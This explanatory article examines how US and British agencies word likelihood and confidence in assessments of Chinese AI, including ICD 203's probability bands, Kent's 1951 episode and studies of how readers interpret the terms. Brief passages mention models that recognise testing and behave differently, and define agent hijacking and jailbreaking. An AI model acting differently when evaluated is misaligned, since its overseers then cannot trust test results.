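# Confidence language in official assessments of rival states' AI capabilities

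## What an official assessment of a rival's AI is

An official assessment of a rival's AI is a government body's judgment of how good another country's AI is. For example, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported on 1 May that the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". Governments draw on such judgments when they decide how tightly to control exports of computer chips, what their armed forces should buy and how strongly to warn companies about foreign software. The best-documented examples are US assessments of Chinese AI.

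Three terms determine what a reader may conclude from CAISI's sentence. The *frontier* means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, but CAISI compared only models that companies had released, so its sentence is about the *public frontier*. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it on machines they choose, as CAISI did. The eight-month figure comes from *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring that testers use to compare models. On CAISI's benchmarks, V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

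A reader can fairly safely conclude from the sentence that a publicly available Chinese model performs on a certain set of tests like an American model from the previous August. It doesn't support conclusions about what Chinese companies keep in-house or what the Chinese army can do with AI. CAISI gave error ranges for the models' scores but not for its estimate of "about" eight months, so readers have to guess how precise that estimate is.

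### Who makes these assessments

Intelligence agencies have done this kind of work longest. The US agencies give Congress an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment each year. Tulsi Gabbard, who was then Director of National Intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate's intelligence committee in March. Her full speech is in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). When the government needs a full answer to a single question, the agencies write a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal judgment they agree on together. Defence ministries also assess rivals so they can plan against them. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly report on China's armed forces, and military intelligence staffs help draft the national estimates.

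The testing institutes are newcomers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess the state of international competition in AI, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The release contains both the testers' findings and a cabinet secretary's comment, so it matters who is speaking. The testers found the widest gap on software and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

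Legislative committees also assess rivals' AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report in November after seven months of work. They collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, heard classified briefings, used tests run by others, and put part of the result in a classified annex. Their chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They did not give a figure of their own, and they recommended what Congress and the government should do.

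### Estimates and laboratory evaluations

An intelligence estimate and a laboratory evaluation can reach similarly worded conclusions through quite different work. A laboratory has the model it is evaluating. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A typical result in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that, over ten runs on a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, the model reached step 17 on average and the end once. Anyone with the same model and simulated network could repeat the test and count the results themselves.

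Analysts who write an estimate of a rival's AI seldom have access to the system itself. They work from photographs, informants, published papers, trade figures and other evidence, some of which the rival may have planted. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), requires US intelligence analysts to describe how good their sources are, allow for deception, distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and weigh other explanations. It also forbids them from shaping an assessment to suit a policy, a rule that does not apply to congressional committees.

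Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office for most of the 1950s and 1960s, gave an example in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that is still useful for distinguishing the kinds of statement in an assessment. A briefing officer points at a map and makes three statements: there is a new airfield here, and its longest runway is 10,000 feet; it is almost certainly a military airfield; and the country that built it could easily lengthen the runways, and sooner or later probably will. A camera recorded the runway. That the airfield is military is a judgment from good but circumstantial evidence, such as the presence of only military aircraft, and Kent put its probability at about 90%. Whether the country will lengthen the runways may be something no one can know, because it may not have decided yet.

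In CAISI's work on DeepSeek, the count of solved tasks is an observed fact, like the runway. The eight-month gap is a judgment, though a well-grounded one, because someone had to choose the benchmarks, decide how much each should count, and convert scores into dates. DeepSeek made different choices and put its own model 3 to 6 months behind, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Any answer to whether Chinese companies will catch up by 2030 is a forecast, as with the lengthening of the runway.

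The tally can also mislead. Scores are often too high, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), because developers can optimise for any task that is specified precisely enough for a benchmark. They are too low when a model fails because of an incidental feature of the test rather than the task itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

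### What "capability" can mean

The word "capability" has at least four meanings in these documents, and an assessor can be right about a rival's capability in one sense and badly wrong about it in another.

The plainest sense of a country's AI capability is what its best released model can do. Testers can measure this, but their answers can differ. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, quoted a UK AISI finding that recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro, matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier on cyber tasks. CAISI had placed V4 Pro eight months behind across five subjects. These findings need not conflict, since the two offices tested the model on different tasks, and the British gap itself grew somewhat on longer exercises. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese developers, under industry constraints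 and Beijing's policy priorities, are also pursuing other kinds of progress, which a single figure for the gap leaves out.

Unreleased models are also hard to assess. Companies hold models for weeks or months before release and deliberately withhold some. The House committees compared a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Outsiders can test Zhipu's model but mostly have to take Anthropic's word about Mythos Preview. Foreign testers cannot run a Chinese model that its maker has not released. The gap between the two countries' best models could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their best public models.

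Capability can also mean the chips, data centres, money, electricity and engineers that companies use to train and run models. These resources affect next year's models more than this year's. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case an American one. If they are right, the test scores still measure what Chinese models can do, but they are weaker evidence of what Chinese laboratories could build unaided.

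Finally, an assessor may mean what the state or its army can do with AI. Before a targeting staff can rely on a good model, people have to connect it to sensors and weapons and fit it into the way commanders work. Gabbard told the senators that armed forces had already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. And since anyone can download an open-weight model, an army can use one that its own country could not have built.

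Intentions are separate from all four. Gabbard called China the most capable competitor in AI and added, in the same sentence, that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Test results and chip counts bear on the first claim, which is about ability, while plans, budgets and speeches bear on the second, which is about intention. A government may aim for more than it can achieve, and its aims can change much faster than it can build data centres.

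### Likelihood, confidence level and calibration

*Likelihood* is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. A commuter who says the 8:15 will "probably" be late, meaning about seven mornings in ten, is stating a likelihood. ICD 203 lists the words US analysts may use to express likelihood and gives a percentage range for each.

A *confidence level* is a rating, usually high, moderate or low, of how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Suppose two people look at a used car and both think it will probably last the winter. One has heard it start. The other is a mechanic who has had the engine apart. Their likelihood is the same and their confidence is not, and the practical difference is that one new fact, a patch of oil on the drive, say, ought to move the first person a good deal further than the mechanic. (The "95% confidence intervals" in CAISI's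 reports are something else again, statistical ranges around a score.)

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If an assessor is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true. James Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* describes how Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. Anyone can check a forecaster's calibration by collecting the days given a 70% chance of rain and counting the wet ones, though a single dry day proves nothing. An office that issues one or two judgments a year about Chinese AI gives readers very few to check.

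### The "serious possibility" of 1951

Kent began to care about this because of an embarrassment. In March 1951 the American agencies had to judge whether Moscow would have its satellite states attack Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Stalin three years before. Their estimate, NIE-29, appeared on 20 March, and its full conclusion survives in the CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a declassified paper from that spring. NIE-29 said the agencies could not determine whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. The Kremlin might believe that the satellites could win without drawing in the West, or that Western support for Yugoslavia would make the war not worth fighting, or it might be ready to risk a general war regardless. But because the satellites' military and propaganda preparations were evident, NIE-29 concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

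A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent replied that his own were around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised him, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the text and agreed to it, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so they had agreed on the wording without agreeing on how likely an attack was. The confusion came at a bad time, as Washington, London and Paris were deciding how much economic and military aid to give Yugoslavia.

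The agencies kept using the phrase "serious possibility" even after the discovery that Board members had taken it to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. On 4 May 1951 they published the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29*. Heavy Soviet equipment was still arriving in Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania, and the satellites had become more able to attack with little or no warning. The agencies had learned nothing new about the Kremlin's decision. They properly separated ability from intention, but they left the likelihood vague. They wrote that events gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility" and again attached no odds. It is hard to see what emphasis could add to so wide a range. No invasion came in 1951, but that does not settle which Board member was right, because an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

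As a remedy, Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, proposed using "possible" without adjectives, and only for things whose odds nobody could estimate. Everything else would get one of five grades of likelihood, each with a number. Some of their colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a "bogus precision" and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent agreed that many readers would miss it, and deplored that. Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary but kept pestering his associates about it for years.

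If an official assessment overestimates a rival's AI, the government may race against capabilities the rival doesn't have, and if it underestimates the AI, the government learns the rival's actual capabilities late.

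## The rules for words of probability and levels of confidence

Kent never got his colleagues to agree on a vocabulary for likelihood, but US intelligence analysts have one now. In January 2015 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the version of ICD 203 that sets it out. Congress had pushed for such standards after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, passing a law in 2004 that ordered checks on whether intelligence reports express their uncertainty properly. ICD 203 binds only the intelligence agencies, so CAISI's testers and congressional committees can word their reports as they like.

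### Seven bands of likelihood

To put a likelihood into words, an analyst must choose from ODNI's list, which offers two terms for each band.

| Likelihood | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 01–05% | almost no chance | remote |
| 05–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
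| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one column. A report that mixes columns must include a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

The bands vary in width from four percentage points for "almost certain" to twenty-five for "likely". An official who reads that a rival will "likely" do something therefore learns only that the odds are between slightly better than even and four to one. No term stands for 0% or 100%, and "serious possibility" and plain "possible" are gone. Some of Kent's words have also changed meaning. He thought there was about a 90% chance that his newly photographed airfield was military and called it "almost certainly" military, but under ICD 203 he would have to write "very likely".

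### Confidence gets a sentence of its own

Analysts should also explain how confident they are in the basis for a major judgment. They can do that in ordinary prose, but if they use a confidence level, such as "high confidence", they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that China will likely close the gap" breaks the rule, and a reader could easily mistake "high" for the likelihood. The analyst has to write that China will likely close the gap, then say in a separate sentence that the agency has high confidence in this judgment and why.

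A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, describes the rule's history. Senior officials kept complaining that they could not tell what confidence statements meant. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the drafters of national estimates and of the President's Daily Brief to state probability and confidence separately. Other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended the separation to all the agencies.

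### What has to stand behind the words

Most of ICD 203 concerns the reasoning behind a judgment. For example, suppose an analyst judges it likely that a Chinese company has an unreleased model much better than anything it has published.

The analyst should describe the sources and their weaknesses. If the judgment rests on remarks by two former employees, readers need to know how the two got their information, how old it is, whether they have a motive to exaggerate and whether the company might have wanted the remarks overheard. The analyst is probably also assuming that the company still holds its models back for some months before release, as it used to. When a judgment depends on an assumption like that, the report should state the assumption and explain how the judgment would change if it is wrong.

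ODNI also wants analysts to assess alternative explanations, such as the possibility that the company has put its chips into serving customers and has nothing waiting to be released. This matters most when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have serious consequences. Analysts should also name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment, such as a sudden rise in the company's rented computing or the departure of the team that trains its largest models. If last year's report called the same thing a roughly even chance, the new one should point out the change and explain whether new information or different reasoning caused it.

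ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid hard judgments for fear of being wrong. But it says analysts "should" carry out nearly all of these duties, while they "must" follow the rules on vocabulary and separate sentences. An analyst could therefore use every probability word correctly and still not show readers what the judgment is based on. The agencies' regular reviews of finished reports are supposed to catch this.

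### High, moderate and low

ICD 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence, leaving that to others. It lists factors that confidence may be based on: the logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic.

The usual working definitions come from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates and prints a box headed "What We Mean When We Say" in its reports. In the box in its 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, *high* confidence generally meant that the information was high-quality or that the nature of the issue allowed a solid judgment, though the judgment could still be wrong. *Moderate* meant that the information was credibly sourced and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. *Low* meant that the information was of doubtful credibility or plausibility,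 that it was too fragmentary to support solid inferences, or that there were serious concerns about the sources.

These descriptions are sensible but imprecise. The Council does not say how much corroboration is enough, and "plausible" is close to a statement of likelihood, which the rating is supposed to be separate from.

According to the National Intelligence University paper, the agencies mostly agreed on the three labels but not on how to assign them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also counted the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies with the same evidence about a Chinese laboratory could therefore report different confidence levels only because their criteria differed. The paper also suggests that analysts gave most reports "moderate" by default, which would make the rating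 nearly useless for telling one judgment from another. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018.

An assessment can also give a confidence rating in place of a likelihood. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* objects that this sentence, like many others in the estimate, contains no word of likelihood. Readers learn that the evidence was good but have to guess whether the agencies thought the claim was 80% or 99% likely.

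### Sylvania and Freedonia

The university's paper uses two examples with invented countries to show that likelihood and confidence cannot vary independently. In the plausible example, analysts write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this judgment. In the nonsensical one, they write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade tomorrow but that they have low confidence in this judgment.

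"Probably" means 55–80%. Countries hardly ever invade a neighbour on any given day, so analysts who say an invasion is probable must have substantial evidence, perhaps troops at the border and a fairly reliable report of an order. One more good source could raise or lower their estimate, which fits moderate confidence. "Almost certainly" means at least 95%. Because invasions are so rare, reaching 95% takes excellent evidence, and analysts who then rate their evidence as fragmentary or suspect contradict themselves. They should lower the likelihood or admit that their evidence is better than they said.

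Middling likelihoods are easier to combine with either high or low confidence. "Roughly even chance" goes with high confidence if a well-placed source reports that Sylvania's cabinet is split and will vote tonight, and with low confidence if the reports conflict and analysts don't know which to believe. Confidence is harder to assign when someone who knows very little about Sylvania writes that it "will almost certainly not invade tomorrow". The likelihood is sound because invasions are rare, but the agencies have no common rule on whether that rarity counts as evidence, so it is unclear whether confidence should be low.

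The underlying difficulty, according to the university's paper, is that the same factors determine both ratings, which makes them "separate but not separable". A writer at the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) had already doubted that the confidence levels in the 2007 Iran estimate were independent of its likelihood words. The confidence levels were the main novelty in 2007, and the writer found that readers could interpret the Iran estimate fairly easily with a chart of probability terms from a 1974 Pentagon estimate of China's strategic forces.

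Even so, readers still need some sign of how easily new evidence should move a judgment, as with the mechanic and the used car.

### Four options for confidence levels

The university's paper offers colleagues four options. One is to *reinforce* the levels, which means keeping them and writing one clear set of criteria for every agency. The paper suggests this might cure the habit of defaulting to "moderate", provided that the agencies test the criteria first and accept that the test may fail. But this option assumes that the concept itself is sound, and the paper suggests that the concept may be the problem.

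Refining confidence levels would mean rebuilding the concept. It came from statistics, where statisticians use a formula to calculate the interval from the data. Intelligence analysts adopted the term without the formula, so someone would have to work out how a given body of evidence leads to a given level.

The case for *replacing* confidence levels is that years of revised guidance have failed to show that they give readers an accurate picture of uncertainty, and that AI and advanced analytics may offer better ways of calculating and conveying it. A simple replacement would be a range of probabilities whose width reflects the evidence, so that analysts who know a lot might give "70–80%" and analysts who know little might give "40–90%".

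There is also a case for *doing nothing*. By the paper's account, each new round of guidance has left analysts confused, and another might do the same. But officials would go on reading labels whose meaning depends on the agency, and the paper called for serious thought about refining or replacing the confidence levels. ODNI has so far done neither in ICD 203. The directive's later amendments deal with an ombudsman and annual training, and the three levels remain undefined.

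### The British yardstick

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the UK's intelligence analysts, sets out the British rules in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, devised the first version of the probability scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and used the scale publicly in its updates on the war in Ukraine.

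| British term | British range (approximate) | US term or terms for that range |
|---|---|---|
| remote chance | above 0 to 5% | almost no chance |
| highly unlikely | 10–20% | very unlikely |
| unlikely | 25–35% | unlikely |
| realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% | unlikely, or roughly even chance |
| likely or probable | 55–75% | likely |
| highly likely | 80–90% | very likely |
| almost certain | 95% to below 100% | almost certain |

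The American bands touch, whereas the British ones have gaps of about five points between them. The gaps keep neighbouring terms distinct, but an analyst who thinks something is 38% likely has to raise or lower the estimate to find a word for it, and there is no word for exactly 50%. The more serious mismatch between the two scales is just below 50%. If a British and an American analyst both thought there was a 42% chance that a Chinese laboratory would catch up this year, the first would write "realistic possibility" and the second "unlikely", and their readers would think they disagreed.

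PHIA has gone further than ODNI on confidence. British analysts also use high, moderate and low, but they reach the rating with a common evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They also state where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it. Volatility is important for AI because a judgment about a Chinese company could rest on excellent sources and still deserve a lower rating if the field is likely to change within months. PHIA's public guidance does not explain how the three criteria combine into a rating, so outsiders can't check one. The *Common Analytical Standards*, which PHIA published on the same day, would help outsiders more by requiring a judgment to contain a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe, so that events can contradict it.

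### How readers understand the words

A list of terms only works if writers and readers use the listed meanings. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested this by asking 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight phrases. On average, the best fit for "almost certainly" was 83.5%, practically the same as for "very likely" (82.9%). The best fit for "remote chance" was 23%, higher than for "very unlikely".

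The researchers then built a new list of ranges from the Canadians' answers and tested it on 27 British analysts. The analysts' readings fell inside the new list's ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American list and 56% for the list Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, though, the British analysts were closer to the American list than to their own. The groups were small, and the new list did especially well on the extreme phrases, where the American bands are very narrow. Wider bands at the extremes would match ordinary usage better, but they would make it harder to single out a very small risk.

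The largest study of ordinary readers is *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, in which Budescu, Por and colleagues showed people sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They collected almost 11,000 responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. The panel uses "very likely" for anything above 90%, but most readers took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. In every sample, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers printed the panel's range beside the word, the share of best guesses that fell inside the range rose from 27% to 40%. Most guesses still fell outside it, perhaps partly because the panel's ranges overlap: "likely" means above 66% and so includes everything that is "very likely".

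ICD 203 has no such overlaps. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested ICD 203's terms on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability that the writers could have meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click through to the directive's table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word. The researchers scored how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one.

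Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought this score was too harsh. Wintle and colleagues had divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the full span of the two. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 60–75%, that range falls entirely inside the official 55–80%, yet the reader scores only 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data using the share of the reader's range that falls inside the official one, which gives this reader 100%.

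| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best guess inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Words, with the range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of score changes how well each format does but hardly affects their ranking. Printing the percentages beside the words helps a lot, and putting them in a table elsewhere, which is closest to what the agencies do, helps only a little. One reason is that fewer than half of the readers with a link to the table ever clicked on it, and those who did clicked for about two sentences in eight. Readers had the most trouble with "unlikely" in both analyses. Even with the range in front of them, readers gave a best guess outside it nearly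 one time in five. The participants were volunteers from the general public, so officials who read such reports every week may do better.

### The objection about false precision

British analysts nonetheless write "likely" with no figure beside it. PHIA explains that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and that readers would take a figure such as 55% to be more exact than it is. The analysts Kent called poets had the same worry. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit where a man named Barnes spent eight years getting analysts to add scores out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff there also feared that readers would think the numbers had been calculated scientifically.

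This argument is strong against writing "62%" but much weaker against printing a range. "Likely" already means 55–80% under ICD 203, so an analyst who prints "55–80%" beside it claims no extra precision, and the reader doesn't have to look up the term. An analyst whose evidence supports nothing narrower than 30–80% can also write that range, while no single term on either country's list covers it. In the Canadian unit the resistance wore off, and Barnes reported that people gave the judgments closer attention once they included numbers, though this is one man's account of his own project.

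In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), Collins and Mandel found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (2024), Thaler, Toma and Wang found that people with an incentive to persuade use words strategically. Both findings suggest that words are risky for services whose analysts must not shape an assessment to suit a policy.

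Numbers also have problems. Ho and colleagues point out that readers may take "70%" to mean at least, at most or about 70%. Numbers also don't reliably protect a forecaster's reputation. Collins and Mandel found that they helped when something the forecaster had given a low probability happened, hurt when a low-probability forecast turned out right, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

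Researchers also disagree about how to print the numbers. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) recommends always putting a range beside the word and letting report writers narrow it when they know more, for example "likely (65–75%)". Mandel and Irwin are wary of brackets that only repeat the official definition. If an analyst writes that an attack next week is "likely [55–80%]", readers may take 55–80% as the analyst's own estimate for that attack, when it is only the general definition of the word. The analyst might privately believe 75–85%, which overlaps both "likely" and "very likely" but fits neither. Mandel and Irwin suggest that agencies could drop the words and print the analyst's own range. In an experiment with 1,202 people on NATO's list of terms, ranges alone and ranges beside words both got the meaning across better than words alone.

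## What published assessments of China's AI say, and how sure they sound

In their public reports on China's AI, the US intelligence agencies use few of ICD 203's likelihood words and give no confidence levels. They use those words mostly for China's aims and rarely for its capabilities.

### The Annual Threat Assessments of 2025 and 2026

The agencies' strongest wording is in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), which says China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power" by 2030. In ICD 203, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, but here it applies only to the existence of a strategy, which may fail. A country could also become the most influential AI power without having the most advanced models, by persuading the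 rest of the world to adopt its cheaper ones.

The agencies also described another intention, writing that the Chinese army "probably plans" to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news and imitate people online. They used no likelihood words for what China can already do, stating that Chinese firms are world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. They also wrote without hedging that China will struggle to make high-quality 7-nanometre chips in volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. That judgment is more useful because it gives readers a condition to watch.

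A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI about a page and China about three sentences. It called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said China aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. It also said China is using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI quickly. The passage contains no ICD 203 likelihood term or confidence level. The previous year's "almost certainly has a strategy" became "aims", and "most influential" became "leader". ICD 203 asks agencies to point out such changes, but they did not, so readers can't tell whether there was new evidence or an editor shortened the sentence. Editing seems likelier, since nothing nearby hints at new evidence.

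The assessment uses a likelihood word about Chinese AI only once, in its section on Asia, and again the judgment is about intentions. It says China "will likely" continue working to keep the United States dependent on it for goods such as critical minerals and drug ingredients, while speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI.

Elsewhere in the 2026 assessment, the agencies used likelihood words freely, including "almost certainly" about a dozen times. They applied that phrase even to the claim that Beijing will consider "a variety of factors" before deciding whether to use force against Taiwan, which hardly anyone would doubt. They also used likelihood words for capabilities, writing that China "probably possesses" chemical and biological weapons capabilities and that its army "probably is making steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would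 need to seize Taiwan. So the agencies will hedge a judgment about capability in a public document, but they did not do so for AI.

The agencies didn't always follow ICD 203 when they used its probability terms. They wrote that Chinese officials "probably fear" that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will make Washington more willing to attack in a crisis, and that this is "likely driving" China towards arms control talks. "Probably" and "likely" mean the same in ICD 203 but belong to separate sets of terms, and the agencies left out the note that the directive requires when the sets are mixed. More seriously, if each word means 55–80% and the second judgment assumes the first is true, the chance that both are right is between 30% and 64%. A reader would hardly guess from "probably" and "likely" that the whole claim might be less likely than not.

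The agencies' claim that China is the strongest competitor is safe to make without a hedge, mainly because it is vague. It would be true whether China were two months or two years behind, and the agencies did not say which was closer to their view.

### The Pentagon's report of December 2025

The Department of War's yearly report on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, states that progress by Chinese companies and universities on language models in 2024 "has narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models. It does not specify how wide the gap had been, how far it had narrowed, or which tests the claim refers to. The report came out just before Christmas 2025, when the progress it described was already a year old.

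The department sounded just as certain about chips, although these are much harder to observe than released models. It wrote that limited access to the best AI chips was still holding back China's AI sector. It also wrote that DeepSeek and its parent company had approximately 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series chips, and that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain approximately two million chip dies (the cut pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It hedged these figures only with "approximately" and named no source beside either one. It was more careful about DeepSeek's own work, writing that the researchers "claim" the efficiency gains in a DeepSeek paper.

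The department used likelihood words when it wrote about the future. It judged that commercial AI "probably will benefit" the Chinese army's cyber operations, citing examples of state-affiliated hackers using AI to scout networks, deceive people and refine commands. It also wrote that advanced chips "will almost certainly underwrite" the army's concept of AI-driven warfare. That claim is hard to disprove, because the concept already assumes such chips.

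The most informative passage on the army's actual abilities has no likelihood word, but it is informative because it gives the reasons for the department's judgment. Chinese arms makers had advertised drones and aircraft with AI features, including at the 2024 Zhuhai air show. The department judged that these features were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks, because the unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

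The previous year's Pentagon report also explained its reasoning well. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes a passage on why the Chinese army might want AI for propaganda. According to the passage, Chinese military researchers had complained that the army lacked staff with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing material for foreigners. Three months after the Pentagon report, the intelligence agencies told Congress that the army "probably plans" to use language models for such work, but did not mention the complaint.

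### CAISI's "probably"

ICD 203 does not bind CAISI, but the wording of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is closer to the spirit of the directive than that of either threat assessment. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. In July, CAISI concluded that the model was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model when it was released". It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as well on cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Those dates put it about six months behind GPT-5.2 overall and four months behind Opus 4.6 in cyber, though CAISI did not state these gaps itself.

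CAISI did not define "probably". A reader who knows ICD 203 would take it to mean 55–80%, but CAISI did not say it uses the directive's scale, and its testers may have meant 90%.

Even so, the scores justify some hedging. CAISI published scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rival open-weight model, on eight benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was ahead on six and behind on two, but the models' error margins overlap on seven. On PortBench, for example, which tests models on translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 (±4.5) and V4 Pro 43.8 (±5.4). The exception was a set of hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 led 39 to 32, but CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks.

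CAISI dropped the "probably" when it compared GLM-5.2 with the best American models, writing that the model was "significantly less capable" in cyber. The gap was much larger in this comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on a browser component, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57. CAISI used likelihood words properly by hedging only the close comparison.

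It was less consistent about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, for example, to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. In the executive summary, GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. In the section on hijacking, it is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models, with no mention of their origin. The second claim is firmer and broader, so an official who read only the summary would get a different judgment.

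CAISI also presented the developer's claims alongside its own results. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and that had not leaked into training data. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results for cyber skills, security or safeguards. Readers can see from this layout who measured what, which they never can in the threat assessments.

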